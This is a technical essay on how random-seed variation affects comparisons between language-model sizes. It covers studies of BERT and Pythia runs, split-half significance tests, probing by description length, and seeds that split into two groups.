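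Turning the half-and-half splits into a p-value would be a mistake. In *Properties of Balanced Permutations*, Southworth, Kim and Owen (2009) examined a closely related method from genetics, which shuffles the data so that each new group contains equal parts of both original groups. The resulting p-values were too small, because the observed grouping gives a more extreme result than all of the shuffled ones more often than it should by chance.

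Noise in the middle size can also distort a trend over three sizes. Zhong and colleagues correlated each item's improvement from MINI to MEDIUM with its improvement from MEDIUM to LARGE and found a correlation of zero. An item that MEDIUM already gets right every time has no room to improve, which lowers the correlation. Seed noise lowers it too. If the MEDIUM runs do well on an item by chance, the first improvement looks too large and the second too small. Among items with similar MEDIUM accuracy, the correlation was positive, between 0.03 and 0.33. With one run per size, a lucky middle run can also produce a rise followed by a fall.

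### Fifty fine-tuned runs from ten pretrainings

Pseudoreplication is an old problem in biology. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects* quotes the ecologist Hurlbert, who defined it as using inferential statistics where "treatments are not replicated (though samples may be)" or where the replicates are not independent. In *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020) give the example of a treatment applied to pregnant rodents. Even if the hypothesis is about the pups, the replicates are the mothers, so ten pups from one mother don't count as ten replicates. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found the error in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

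*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes a network simulation that produces a million data packets from one run with one seed. Together, those packets count as one independent observation. The paper recommends ten seeds as a practical minimum.

Comparing one small model with one large model on 100,000 test items fits the first half of Hurlbert's definition of pseudoreplication, because there are many samples but only one model of each size. Treating the 50 fine-tuned runs per size in the BERT study as independent replicates would fit the second half, because each group of five runs shares a pretraining seed.

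When Zhong and colleagues treated all 50 runs of each size as independent, their lower bound for MINI against LARGE was 6%. They then combined the five fine-tuned runs from each pretraining seed into a single prediction per item, leaving ten independent predictions per item for each size. The bound fell to about 4%.

Not all of that fall corrects an error. The bound tends to rise with the number of runs, because more runs reduce the noise that hides decaying items. With combined predictions, it rises from 1.9% with two pretraining seeds to 4.0% with ten. Combining the runs also changes the question slightly, because it compares small committees of fine-tuned models instead of single ones. The true share could well be 6% or more, but the theorem supports only the 4% figure.

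The team also constructed a case where the theorem fails for runs that share a pretraining seed. Suppose that on some item 10% of small pretrained models succeed after every fine-tuning and the other 90% always fail, while every large pretrained model succeeds after 20% of its fine-tunings. The large size is better on average (0.2 against 0.1), so the item isn't decaying. With two pretraining seeds per size and any number of fine-tunings, both small models will always succeed in 1% of cases, giving an observed difference of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The null difference cannot fall below −0.5, because each mixed group contains only one small model. The null distribution therefore doesn't account for these false discoveries at a threshold of −0.8.

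Zhong and colleagues think such cases are rare in practice, and pretraining variance in their data is small. Still, sharing pretraining seeds across runs makes the accuracy estimates less precise. The variances they report imply that, on an average item, the 50 MINI runs estimate accuracy as precisely as about 22 independent runs would, and the 50 LARGE runs as precisely as about 32.

Knopov and Shvai avoided the problem differently. The MultiBERTs release has 125 fine-tuned runs per task, five for each pretraining seed. They kept only the runs that shared one fine-tuning seed, which left 25 independent runs. On each of the three tasks they examined, the variance of accuracy among those 25 runs was within 20% of the variance among all 125.

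Fine-tuning a checkpoint more times can't make up for missing pretraining runs. Jordan fine-tuned a BERT-Base checkpoint and a BERT-Large checkpoint 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase test. After he removed the variation due to the finite test set, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points for Base and 2.08 for Large. This compares the two checkpoints very precisely, but we can't tell from it whether large models in general are so much less stable on MRPC, because each size had only one pretraining seed.

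### Testing each item separately

Another way to count decaying items is to test each one and then correct for the number of tests. Zhong and colleagues tried this first, using Fisher's exact test, which gives a p-value for the difference between two proportions, followed by the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which compares the number of small p-values with the number expected by chance. Suppose 2% of items have p-values below 0.005. If no item were decaying, about 0.5% would fall that low by chance. Subtracting this from the 2% gives an estimate that at least 1.5% of items are decaying.

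With few runs, the p-values can't get small enough. Even if two small runs are right and two large runs wrong, the lowest p-value Fisher's test can give is 1 in 6. The split-half method pools information across items instead. If complete reversals almost never occur between the mixed groups, then even a small number of them between the two sizes is informative. Zhong and colleagues compared the two methods on MNLI, tuning the procedure to give Benjamini–Hochberg its best result:

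| Comparison | Pretraining seeds per size | Split-half bound | Benjamini–Hochberg bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINI and LARGE | 2 | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| MINI and LARGE | 6 | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| MINI and LARGE | 10 | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| BASE and LARGE | 2 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| BASE and LARGE | 10 | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The team concluded that two pretraining seeds per size would have been enough to show that decaying items exist, which would have saved 80% of the pretraining. That is a little optimistic, because a bound estimated from two seeds could be positive by chance. Benjamini–Hochberg also has the advantage, not shown in the table, of producing a list of items, whereas the split-half bound is only a number. Identifying the sentences a larger model handles worse still requires that list or a very strict threshold.

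### Pretraining variance and fine-tuning variance

With five fine-tunings for each pretraining seed, the study can also separate the two sources of noise. Score each answer 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. For any item, the average error then splits exactly into three parts:

> error rate = squared bias + pretraining variance + fine-tuning variance

Take an item that 80% of runs get right. Its error rate is 0.2, and its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04. The remaining 0.16 is variance. If every pretrained model succeeds after 80% of its fine-tunings, all of that is fine-tuning variance. If 80% of the pretrained models always succeed and the rest always fail, it is all pretraining variance. Averaged over items, Zhong and colleagues report:

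| Part of the error rate | MINI | SMALL | MEDIUM | BASE | LARGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.203 | 0.179 | 0.157 | 0.134 | 0.111 |
| Pretraining variance | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Fine-tuning variance | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.043 | 0.043 |

For a study of pretrained representations, pretraining variance is the seed variance and fine-tuning variance is measurement noise. The noise is twice the seed variance in MINI and six times the seed variance in LARGE.

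Measuring the pretraining part takes some care. The obvious method is to average the five fine-tuned runs for each pretraining seed and take the variance of the ten averages. But an average of five runs still contains some fine-tuning noise, so this method overestimates:

> expected variance of the averages = pretraining variance + fine-tuning variance ÷ 5

For LARGE, the uncorrected estimate is 0.007 + 0.0086 = 0.0156, more than double the pretraining variance alone. For MINI it is 0.0242. Without a correction, pretraining variance would seem to fall by about a third from MINI to LARGE, when it falls by more than half. Zhong and colleagues estimate the fine-tuning variance from the spread within each pretraining seed, divide it by five, and subtract the result. They extend the method to any number of nested sources of variance, such as different checkpoints of one fine-tuning run. The method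 needs at least two repeats at each level, so it can't separate the two variances if each pretrained model is fine-tuned only once.

Some decline in pretraining variance with size is inevitable, because larger models are right more often and a model that is always right has no variance. To allow for this, the team compared items with the same squared bias. On MNLI, larger models still had lower pretraining variance at every level of squared bias. They also generally had higher fine-tuning variance, but this is not a separate finding. With right-or-wrong scoring, an item's squared bias determines its accuracy and therefore its total variance, so if pretraining variance falls, fine-tuning variance must rise.

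Scoring the probability that the model gives to the correct answer provides better evidence, because the total isn't fixed. With this scoring, too, LARGE had lower pretraining variance than BASE, and fine-tuning variance generally grew with size. But the ranking of the other sizes by pretraining variance depended on the task and the scoring.

These variances are for single items. Pretraining variance per item falls by more than half from MINI to LARGE, but the standard deviation of overall accuracy stays at 0.2 to 0.3 points, with no visible trend.

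### Using the same null for probes

The split-half null should also work for probes that give a right or wrong answer for each test word. This is an inference from the proof, since Zhong and colleagues did not test any probes. With ten runs at each of two sizes, the procedure would be:

1. Train five part-of-speech probes on each run, each from a different probe seed, and test them all on the same words.
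2. Let the five probes of each run vote, so that each run has one answer per word.
3. For each word, subtract the share of small runs that are right from the share of large runs that are right.
4. Repeat the subtraction with two groups that each contain five small and five large runs, and compare the two sets of differences at a threshold.

The result would be a lower bound on the share of words whose part of speech is harder to read from the larger models. Reversing the signs gives a bound on the share whose part of speech is easier to read. Because words from the same sentence are related, the bound would vary more from one experiment to the next, but it would still hold in expectation.

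Step 2 uses a vote because the proof needs each run to be either right or wrong. Averaging the five probes would also give one value per run, but that value could fall in between. When a run can only be right or wrong, a higher average for the larger size means that it does at least as well across the whole distribution of runs. Graded scores don't guarantee this, for the same reason that the theorem failed with the good and bad pretrained models in the counterexample.

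The null removes only seed noise, so any advantage a probe gets from longer activation vectors would still count as an effect of size. Distances between activation vectors would need a different test, because they can't be scored as right or wrong for each item.

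## PolyPythias: probes at five sizes and ten seeds

Zhong and colleagues had enough runs to separate the effect of size from that of the seed, but they studied predictions rather than representations. For PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on the activations of 50 language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Their data can show whether a probe's score varies more with size than with seed, but the published results settle this only in part.

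### What differs between the runs

Each run trained for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. The release includes 154 checkpoints per run: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps. A new seed changes both the initial weights and the make-up of the batches.

The sizes differ in more than their number of parameters. These specifications come from EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M*, the documentation page for the smallest model (EleutherAI is the research group that trained Pythia):

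| Size | Layers | Vector length | Parameters outside the embeddings | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 128 | 1.2 million | 0.0010 |
| 31M | 6 | 256 | 4.7 million | 0.0010 |
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 18.9 million | 0.0010 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 85.1 million | 0.0006 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 302.3 million | 0.0003 |

The embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, hold over 90% of the parameters in the 14M model. The rest of the network therefore grows about 250-fold between 14M and 410M, while the total grows 29-fold. The three smallest sizes share a depth and a learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Between 70M and 160M, the width, depth and learning rate all change, so running more seeds would not show which of them caused a difference between those two sizes.

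A few runs do separate the initial weights from the data. At 160M, van der Wal and colleagues released three runs that differ from the original only in their data and three that differ only in their initial weights. Including the original, that gives four runs for each source of variation. The paper lists these runs but does not analyse them separately. Four runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation (the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate), and runs at a single size cannot show whether the balance between the two sources changes as models grow.

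Seed 0, the original Pythia run, is also a problem at the two smallest sizes. The download address for the 14M model held a model trained on a deduplicated Pile, with repeated text removed, until this was corrected on 27 February 2026. EleutherAI's *Pythia-31M* records the same correction for the 31M model. The nine newer runs at each size, however, used the ordinary Pile. Pythia Paths, an independent note on the Pythia releases, traces the archived benchmark results for seed 0 at both sizes to the deduplicated models.

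The published spread at 14M and 31M therefore includes one run from a slightly different training procedure. If deduplication shifts a score by one seed standard deviation, one such run in ten raises the estimated variance by only about 10%. The effect on the study's measure of agreement between runs could be larger, because that measure compares every run with seed 0.

### Probing by description length

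The probe follows the method that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used on MultiBERTs, with a learned weight for each layer. It multiplies the weighted mix of layers by a matrix with one column per category, which gives a probability for each category. Training adjusts the layer weights and the matrix together to minimise a total cost:

> description length = bits needed to send the correct labels + bits needed to send the probe

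The first quantity, the number of bits needed to send the labels, depends on the probe's predictions. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to send that label. That is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits at 0.9. If the probe gives 51 parts of speech equal probability, each label takes 5.7 bits.

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's weights have moved from a starting distribution that favours weights near zero. A weight that stays near zero adds almost nothing to it. This term discourages memorisation, for which the probe has more capacity on a wider model because it has more weights. The part-of-speech matrix has 6,528 weights for the 14M model and 52,224 for the 410M model.

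Van der Wal and colleagues report two numbers for each probe, one of which is the macro-F1 score. For each category, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores over categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. A run whose probe misses one rare part of speech entirely can therefore lose up to 2 points, which could make macro-F1 less stable across seeds than accuracy.

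The other number is the codelength ratio:

> codelength ratio = description length using the trained model ÷ description length using the untrained model

A ratio of 0.4 means that training the language model cut the number of bits needed to encode the labels to 40% of its original level. Because the untrained model has the same width, the ratio removes some of the advantage that longer vectors give a probe. But models with the same ratio can still need different numbers of bits. If a small model goes from 1,000 bits to 400 and a large one from 800 to 320, both have a ratio of 0.4, although the large one needs 80 fewer bits after training.

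### Probe scores at the five sizes

PolyPythias used seven probing tasks: coreference, grammatical relations between words, named entities, parts of speech, semantic tags, sentiment, and document topic. Macro-F1 rose with model size on both syntactic and semantic tasks. At every size, scores began to improve around step 1,000 and rose quickly until about step 10,000. Most then stayed level, except in the smaller models.

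The codelength ratio ended at similar values across sizes for parts of speech, grammatical relations and coreference. For semantic tasks such as named entities and sentiment, it ended 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the two models above 100 million parameters than in the three below. But the depth and learning rate also change at 100 million parameters, so the gap may not be due to the number of parameters itself.

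The choice of checkpoint can also affect comparisons between sizes. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, benchmark accuracy fell at every size except 410M, and it fell most in the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues link this to saturation, a late decline that earlier work attributes to small models having too few dimensions for their output layer. Part of the gap between sizes at the end of training may therefore come from small models getting worse, and a comparison of the same runs at step 10,000 could find a smaller gap.

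Readers cannot calculate a standardised difference between model sizes for any of these results from the published figures. The paper shows seed standard deviations for the probes only as shaded bands around the curves, without listing the numbers in the main text or appendix. For benchmark accuracy, the plots show medians and interquartile ranges, but van der Wal and colleagues released the evaluation results for all the models, so anyone can calculate the standard deviations.

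If two shaded bands each extend one standard deviation either side of the mean and just touch, the means differ by two standard deviations, assuming equal spreads. A randomly chosen large run would then score higher than a randomly chosen small one about 92% of the time. Bands can overlap even when the difference between the means is statistically significant, because with ten runs per size, a difference of about 0.94 standard deviations is enough to reach the usual 5% level. The 5-point gap on semantic tasks is two or more standard deviations only if the seed standard deviation is at most 2.5 points.

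The bands also include measurement noise. The paper doesn't report repeated probes on the same checkpoint, so we can't tell how much of a band's width comes from the language models and how much from the probes.

### Correlations between the training curves

Van der Wal and colleagues also tested whether measurements on small models predict those on large ones. For each measure, they joined the values from all tasks and checkpoints into one series per size, correlated the series between sizes, and averaged the correlations over pairs of sizes and over seeds. The average correlations were 0.99 for macro-F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the subspace angle, which measures how far the probe's directions move during training. They conclude that the stability of small models' representations strongly indicates that of larger ones.

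The correlations support a narrower conclusion, because they don't measure how high the scores are. If a small model scores 20, 40 and 60 at three checkpoints and a large one scores 50, 70 and 90, the correlation is 1, but the large model is 30 points ahead throughout. Probe scores can therefore depend strongly on size even when the correlations are high, and the same study reports that macro-F1 rises with size.

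Combining the tasks also raises the correlations. If topic classification is harder than part-of-speech tagging at every size, that shared ordering raises the correlation even if the curves within each task have different shapes. The general rise from an untrained model to a trained one has the same effect. The paper reports p-values below 0.001, but the usual test for a correlation checks only for a difference from zero and treats neighbouring checkpoints of a run as independent.

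A more useful baseline would be the correlation between two runs of the same size. Trott had that comparison for attention to the preceding token, but van der Wal and colleagues don't report it for their probes. Without it, a correlation of 0.94 for the subspace angle could reflect a small effect of size or ordinary variation between runs.

There is also an error in how the paper describes the average. Five sizes make 25 ordered pairs, and the printed formula runs over all of them, including the five that pair a size with itself:

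> average correlation = tanh(sum of arctan(r) over the 25 pairs ÷ 25)

With arctan, the result could never exceed 0.66, so "arctan" must be a misprint for the inverse hyperbolic tangent, the standard Fisher transformation. But that function is infinite at a correlation of 1, so the five self-pairs would make the average 1 whatever the values of the other 20 pairs. Since the reported averages are below 1, the calculation must have treated the self-pairs differently. If it left them out, the reported averages need no correction. If it capped them at 0.999, for example, the reported 0.94 would correspond to an average of only about 0.84 between different sizes.

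### Movement within a run

Like the MultiBERTs study, PolyPythias reports angles between the subspaces that probes use. Van der Wal and colleagues compared consecutive checkpoints of the same run, so an angle near 0° means the probe's directions barely changed from one checkpoint to the next. The angle rose until about step 1,000, stayed high until about step 10,000, and then fell to around 20° by the end of training. When a single direction turns by 20°, about 12% of its squared length lies outside the original direction.

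These angles measure how one run changes over time, so the final value of 20° in PolyPythias doesn't show that different seeds learned similar representations. A run could almost stop changing and still use entirely different directions from another run. The MultiBERTs seeds, for example, were more than 80° apart.

Even as a measure of settling, the angle is imperfect. It roughly follows the learning rate, with both peaking around step 2,000 and then declining. The learning rate ends at a tenth of its peak, so smaller updates could explain part of the angle's decline. Two probes trained on the same checkpoint from different starting points might also differ by several degrees, and that noise would remain even if the language model had stopped changing.

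The scale of the angle also depends on the model's width. The semantic-tagging probe has 69 categories, so it can use up to 69 directions. Any two 69-dimensional subspaces of the 14M model's 128 dimensions must share at least ten dimensions, where the angles between them are zero, but in the 410M model's 1,024 dimensions they need not overlap at all. If the reported figure averages over the directions, the same amount of change could produce a smaller angle in the small model.

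### Agreement on individual answers

The study compared seeds directly through their answers to multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two runs each spread their answers evenly over four options. They would agree on 25% of questions by chance. If they agree on 62.5%, kappa is (0.625 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.5.

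Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there. The team suspects the early peak appears because all the models start out choosing the same wrong answers. By the end of training, runs of the same size had similar accuracy but often gave different answers, much like the BERT models Zhong and colleagues studied.

Every comparison was between seed 0 and one of the other nine runs, so the nine values are not independent, and if seed 0 is unusual, it affects all of them. This is a concern at 14M and 31M because the archived seed-0 results come from the deduplicated models. A better estimate would average over all 45 pairs of runs, or over the 36 pairs that leave out seed 0. The study also has no kappa between models of different sizes, so it can't show whether a 14M run and a 410M run disagree more than two runs of the same size do.

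Scores on the gender bias benchmarks varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks with too few or poor questions, rather than to real differences in bias. One way to check would be to split each benchmark in half and see whether runs that look more biased on one half also look more biased on the other. They should if there is a lasting difference between runs rather than just noise from individual questions.

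### Two unusual runs at 410M

To find unusual runs, the team compared final accuracy on four benchmarks where every size beats chance. For each size and benchmark, they looked for seeds more than 2 standard deviations from the mean of the ten. They report two such runs among the 50, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, which were also the only runs with sudden jumps in training loss.

Of the two bad runs, seed 4 was much worse than seed 3. For each 410M run, the paper reports a number from a regression that predicts the run's average z-score over the four benchmarks. It calls these coefficients, but they sum to zero and their variance matches the regression's reported fit, so they are almost certainly the predicted z-scores. They are −2.80 for seed 4, −0.57 for seed 3, and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the other eight. The regression explains 99% of the variance, so the actual scores must be close to these.

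By these figures, seed 3 should not have crossed the threshold. The threshold of 2 is also a poor test with ten runs, because bad runs inflate the standard deviation. If two of ten runs share one low score and the other eight share a higher one, the two low runs lie exactly 2 standard deviations below the mean, however low their score is. The loss spike is better evidence that something went wrong with seed 3.

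Seed 4 alone contributes about 80% of the variance in average accuracy at 410M. Without seeds 3 and 4, the standard deviation would be roughly a tenth as large. Excluding these two runs would therefore change the standardised size difference far more than any refinement of the formula.

A training run that goes wrong can reverse the result of a comparison with one run per size. Suppose, using invented scores, that 160M runs average 60% and ordinary 410M runs average 63%, both with a seed standard deviation of 0.5 points, but that one 410M run in five goes wrong and scores around 57%. The larger model would then look about 3 points better in four studies out of five and about 3 points worse in the other.

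| 410M runs included | Mean | Standard deviation | Standardised difference from 160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 63.0% | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| All runs | 61.8% | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Both rows are correct, but a difference of 1.0 doesn't have its usual meaning here because the scores fall into two clusters instead of a normal distribution. Reporting the difference among ordinary runs, along with how often a run goes wrong, is more informative. A few extra runs help only partly. With three 410M runs, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 49%, and a single bad run lowers the mean by 2 points. The median is safer because it fails only if at least two of the three go wrong, which happens about 10% of the time.

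Leaving out bad runs is reasonable if the claim is about models that trained successfully. The researcher should then set the exclusion rule in advance, base it on something other than the measure under study (a loss spike, for example), and apply it at every size. If the claim is about what the training procedure produces, the researcher has to include the bad runs.

Two bad runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. None of the 40 smaller runs went wrong in this way, but that is only weak evidence that larger models are less stable. If two bad runs fell at random among the 50, both would be in models of the same size about 18% of the time.

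### Training maps

Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for signs of trouble in the weights. They computed 14 statistics for every checkpoint, including the average size of the weights, their variance, and the spread of the singular values (which describe how strongly a weight matrix stretches its input in different directions). They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of five hidden states and estimates how runs move between them. Each run becomes a short path through these states, called a training map.

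The ordinary 410M runs passed through states 0 to 4 in order. Seeds 3 and 4 entered state 2 early, skipped state 3, and jumped to state 4 before falling back to state 0. Their accuracy dropped sharply as the spread of the singular values collapsed. The unusual path began long before accuracy dropped, but training maps predicted final accuracy reliably only when they covered at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, which limits their use as an early warning.

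The predictions used a linear regression on the number of checkpoints a run spent in each state. It explained 99% of the variance in final accuracy at 410M, but only 3% at 160M and between 41% and 75% at the three smaller sizes. With ten runs and five counts that always add up to the same total, random numbers would explain about 44% on average. The 410M result is well above that, but distinguishing seed 4 from the other nine would alone explain about 89%. The regression therefore shows that the maps can identify the failed runs, but it doesn't show that they predict differences among ordinary ones.

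Hidden Markov models fitted to the 31M, 70M or 160M runs did almost as well when the team applied them to the 410M runs, explaining 96% to 97% of the variance, even though none of the smaller runs had failed. But this result depends on the same two 410M runs, and the model fitted to the 14M runs explained only 18%.

The timing of the state changes is one of the few places where the paper prints the spread between seeds as numbers. These averages leave out seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, and the ± figures appear to be standard deviations:

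| Size | Step of move from state 0 to 1 | Step of move from state 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 |

PolyPythias fitted a separate hidden Markov model at each size, so state 2 at 14M may not correspond to state 2 at 410M. The average transition steps therefore don't show that one size reaches a given phase sooner than another. The spread within each size is easier to interpret. At 160M, the ten runs moved from state 1 to state 2 at nearly the same time. At 410M, the standard deviation of that transition step was about 30 times as large, even without the two failed runs. The standard deviation across seeds at 160M would have badly underestimated the variation at 410M on this measure.

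## Seed variation that changes with model size

Seed variation in next-token predictions and task scores also changes with model size. The spread can shrink or grow with size, depending on the measure, and sometimes the runs split into two groups.

### Divergence between two runs' predictions

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much these probabilities differ between two seeds. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

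> KL divergence between runs p and q = sum over all tokens of p(token) × log(p(token) ÷ q(token))

The divergence is zero when the two runs give identical probabilities. Fehlauer and colleagues define convergence as the negative of this divergence, averaged over pairs of seeds and over contexts, so convergence rises towards zero as the runs become more alike.

They preferred this to correlating the runs' predictions because correlations can mislead. Two untrained models both give every token nearly equal probability, but the small deviations are noise, so their predictions barely correlate even though they are nearly identical. Two models that have learned only how common each token is would correlate almost perfectly, even if one were much more confident than the other.

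The study used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 at each of the five PolyPythias sizes, which gives ten pairs per size. It compared their predictions on 4,662 tokens of held-out text from the Pile, at checkpoints from step 0 to step 128,000. Convergence went through four phases:

- **Up to about step 16**, the runs barely change. Their predictions are still close to uniform, so they start out fairly similar.
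- **From about step 16 to 256**, they become much more alike, because they are all learning the same word frequencies.
- **From about step 256 to 2,000**, they move apart as they start to use context.
- **After about step 2,000**, they slowly become more alike again, at a rate that depends on size.

In the third phase, the runs get better at predicting text while becoming less like each other. For example, suppose the next word is "cat" or "dog" with a probability of 40% each, and "bird" with 20%. Two runs that give each word a probability of one third make identical predictions, and each is 0.044 away from the true distribution in KL divergence. Later, one run gives 50%, 30% and 20%, and the other gives 30%, 50% and 20%. Each is now 0.026 from the true distribution, but they are 0.10 from each other.

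In the last phase, larger models converged faster. The smallest models stayed roughly level and ended training about as far apart as they had begun. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions. The learning rate doesn't fully explain the differences between sizes, because the three smallest sizes share a learning rate and still converge differently.

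Seed 3 is a doubtful choice for the five runs at 410M because it is one of the two 410M runs with a sudden jump in training loss. It appears in four of the ten pairs and probably raises the average divergence, so 410M runs without such a jump may be more alike than the study's average suggests.

The average also hides large differences between words. Runs ended close together on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "she", but further apart on rare words than they had started. For nouns, even the 410M runs finished no closer than at initialisation, and in some cases further apart. Among the paper's example tokens, the divergence ranges from 0.01 for "ptions" to 2.87 for "LEY", with mid-range tokens at about 0.41. A seed baseline averaged over all text could therefore be much too low for a study of nouns.

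Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. The MultiBERTs runs showed the last two phases, but their earliest public checkpoint after initialisation comes too late to show the first two.

### From 14 million to 9.7 billion parameters

Fehlauer and colleagues plot the final convergence at each size without listing the values, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give figures for a closely related measure. They combine the runs of one size into a pool by averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. The pool predicts text better than its members do on average, and they call the improvement the spread:

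> spread = average loss of the runs − loss of the pool

This spread equals the average KL divergence between the pool and its members, so it is zero when all the runs agree. To make pools with different numbers of runs comparable, the team multiplies the spread by S/(S − 1), where S is the number of runs.

If the runs' predictions are fairly close, the average KL divergence between two runs is about twice the corrected spread. The last column of this table uses that approximation and the 4.7 bytes per token of the test text, which came from web pages crawled in August 2026. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.)

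| Pythia size | Runs included, out of 10 | Average loss (nats per byte) | Corrected spread (nats per byte) | Approximate divergence between two runs (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 0.915 | 0.0471 | 0.44 |
| 31M | 9 | 0.823 | 0.0435 | 0.41 |
| 70M | 10 | 0.755 | 0.0422 | 0.40 |
| 160M | 9 | 0.658 | 0.0344 | 0.32 |
| 410M | 8 | 0.588 | 0.0297 | 0.28 |

These figures are consistent with Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that larger models end up more alike. The spread falls by only 10% between 14M and 70M, and by another 30% between 70M and 410M. The figures don't show a clear threshold size above which runs agree. The largest drop is between 70M and 160M, where depth and learning rate change along with width.

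Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fit a power law in which the spread is proportional to size^(−γ). For Pythia, γ is 0.14, so a model ten times larger has a spread about 27% lower. The team also measured two other families, DataDecide and Delphi, with three seeds per size. In DataDecide, γ is 0.15 or 0.16, depending on the training text. In Delphi, whose eleven sizes run from 447 million to 9.7 billion parameters, it is 0.20. But the larger models in both families also trained on more text, so their decline isn't due to size alone. The two smallest DataDecide models, at 7 and 29 million parameters, showed no decline, and the team left them out of the fit.

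For small differences, the spread behaves like a variance. Its square root, the corresponding standard deviation, falls by only about a fifth between 14M and 410M. Zhong and colleagues also found lower pretraining variance per item in their largest BERT models, so there is fairly good evidence that seed variation in predictions decreases with model size.

The rate of decline depends on which runs are included. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues excluded any Pythia run whose loss was more than 0.01 nats per byte above the median for its size, which removed four of the ten 14M runs. Including all available runs raises γ from 0.14 to 0.17. The filter also removed the original 160M model, which is the one used in comparisons of the standard Pythia releases. Its excess loss is at least a seventh of the average gap in loss between the 160M and 410M models.

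Large models may still need as many seeds as small ones despite their smaller spread, because the effects of size shrink too. In the Pythia fits, the part of the loss that better models could still remove falls with an exponent of 0.19, faster than the spread. The spread therefore grows from 8% of this remaining error at 14M to 12% at 410M (the shares depend on an estimate of how unpredictable text is). The improvement in loss from doubling model size also shrinks faster than the spread as models grow. These results concern the spread between runs on individual tokens, and the seed variance of an average score can behave differently.

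How fast disagreement between seeds declines with size also depends on the text. The team sorted tokens into six groups by how uncertain a separate 7-billion-parameter model was about them, and kept the groups fixed across sizes. Disagreement fell quickly with size on low-uncertainty tokens and slowly on high-uncertainty ones. It was also higher on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas.

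A seed changes both a model's initial weights and its data order. In the experiment with the team's own character-level models, runs that differed in both had a spread only about 4% larger on average than runs that differed only in initial weights. Varying the initial weights was therefore enough to produce nearly all of the spread, though varying only the data order might also produce a large spread.

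Seed variation in an average score can fall much more steeply with size. *BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports the training loss of BERT models that learn from chemical structures, with five runs per size. The 95% interval is ±0.0090 for the smallest model, Tiny, and ±0.0006 for Base, so the seed standard deviation is about 15 times smaller in Base. With that many runs, chance alone rarely produces a ratio above about three.

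### Runs that split into two groups

A standard deviation describes a set of runs well when most of them lie near the average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models and found tasks on which few runs scored near the average.

Zhao and colleagues asked why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. One explanation is that a model needs a certain size before it can learn the skill. Another is that all-or-nothing scoring makes gradual improvement look sudden. They propose that, at a given size, each run either learns the skill or doesn't, and that the probability of learning it changes gradually with size.

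| Task | Sizes | Seeds per size | Distribution of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers longer than those in training | 1 to 12 layers, or 1 to 12 heads per layer | 200 | Two groups at many sizes |
| Counting over longer ranges than in training | 1 to 8 layers, or 1 to 16 heads per layer | 250 | Two groups at many sizes, with no failing group at the largest |
| Turning statements into questions | 3 to 6 layers | 80 | One group near 70% at 3 layers; at 6 layers, most runs at 100% and some at 0% |
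| MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | 80 | Two groups at 0.5 billion; all runs near or above chance level at 1.5 billion |

The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and at test time had to add 40-digit numbers. The counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to produce 60. Both tasks therefore test whether a run has learned a general method.

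The question task tests which of two rules a model has learned. To turn "The dog that can swim will sleep" into a question, a speaker of English moves "will" to the front. A model that moves the first auxiliary verb would start with "Can". The question examples in the training data fit both rules, so a run can learn either, and the test uses sentences where the rules give different answers. A score of 100% means the run follows the English rule, and 0% means it follows the first-auxiliary rule.

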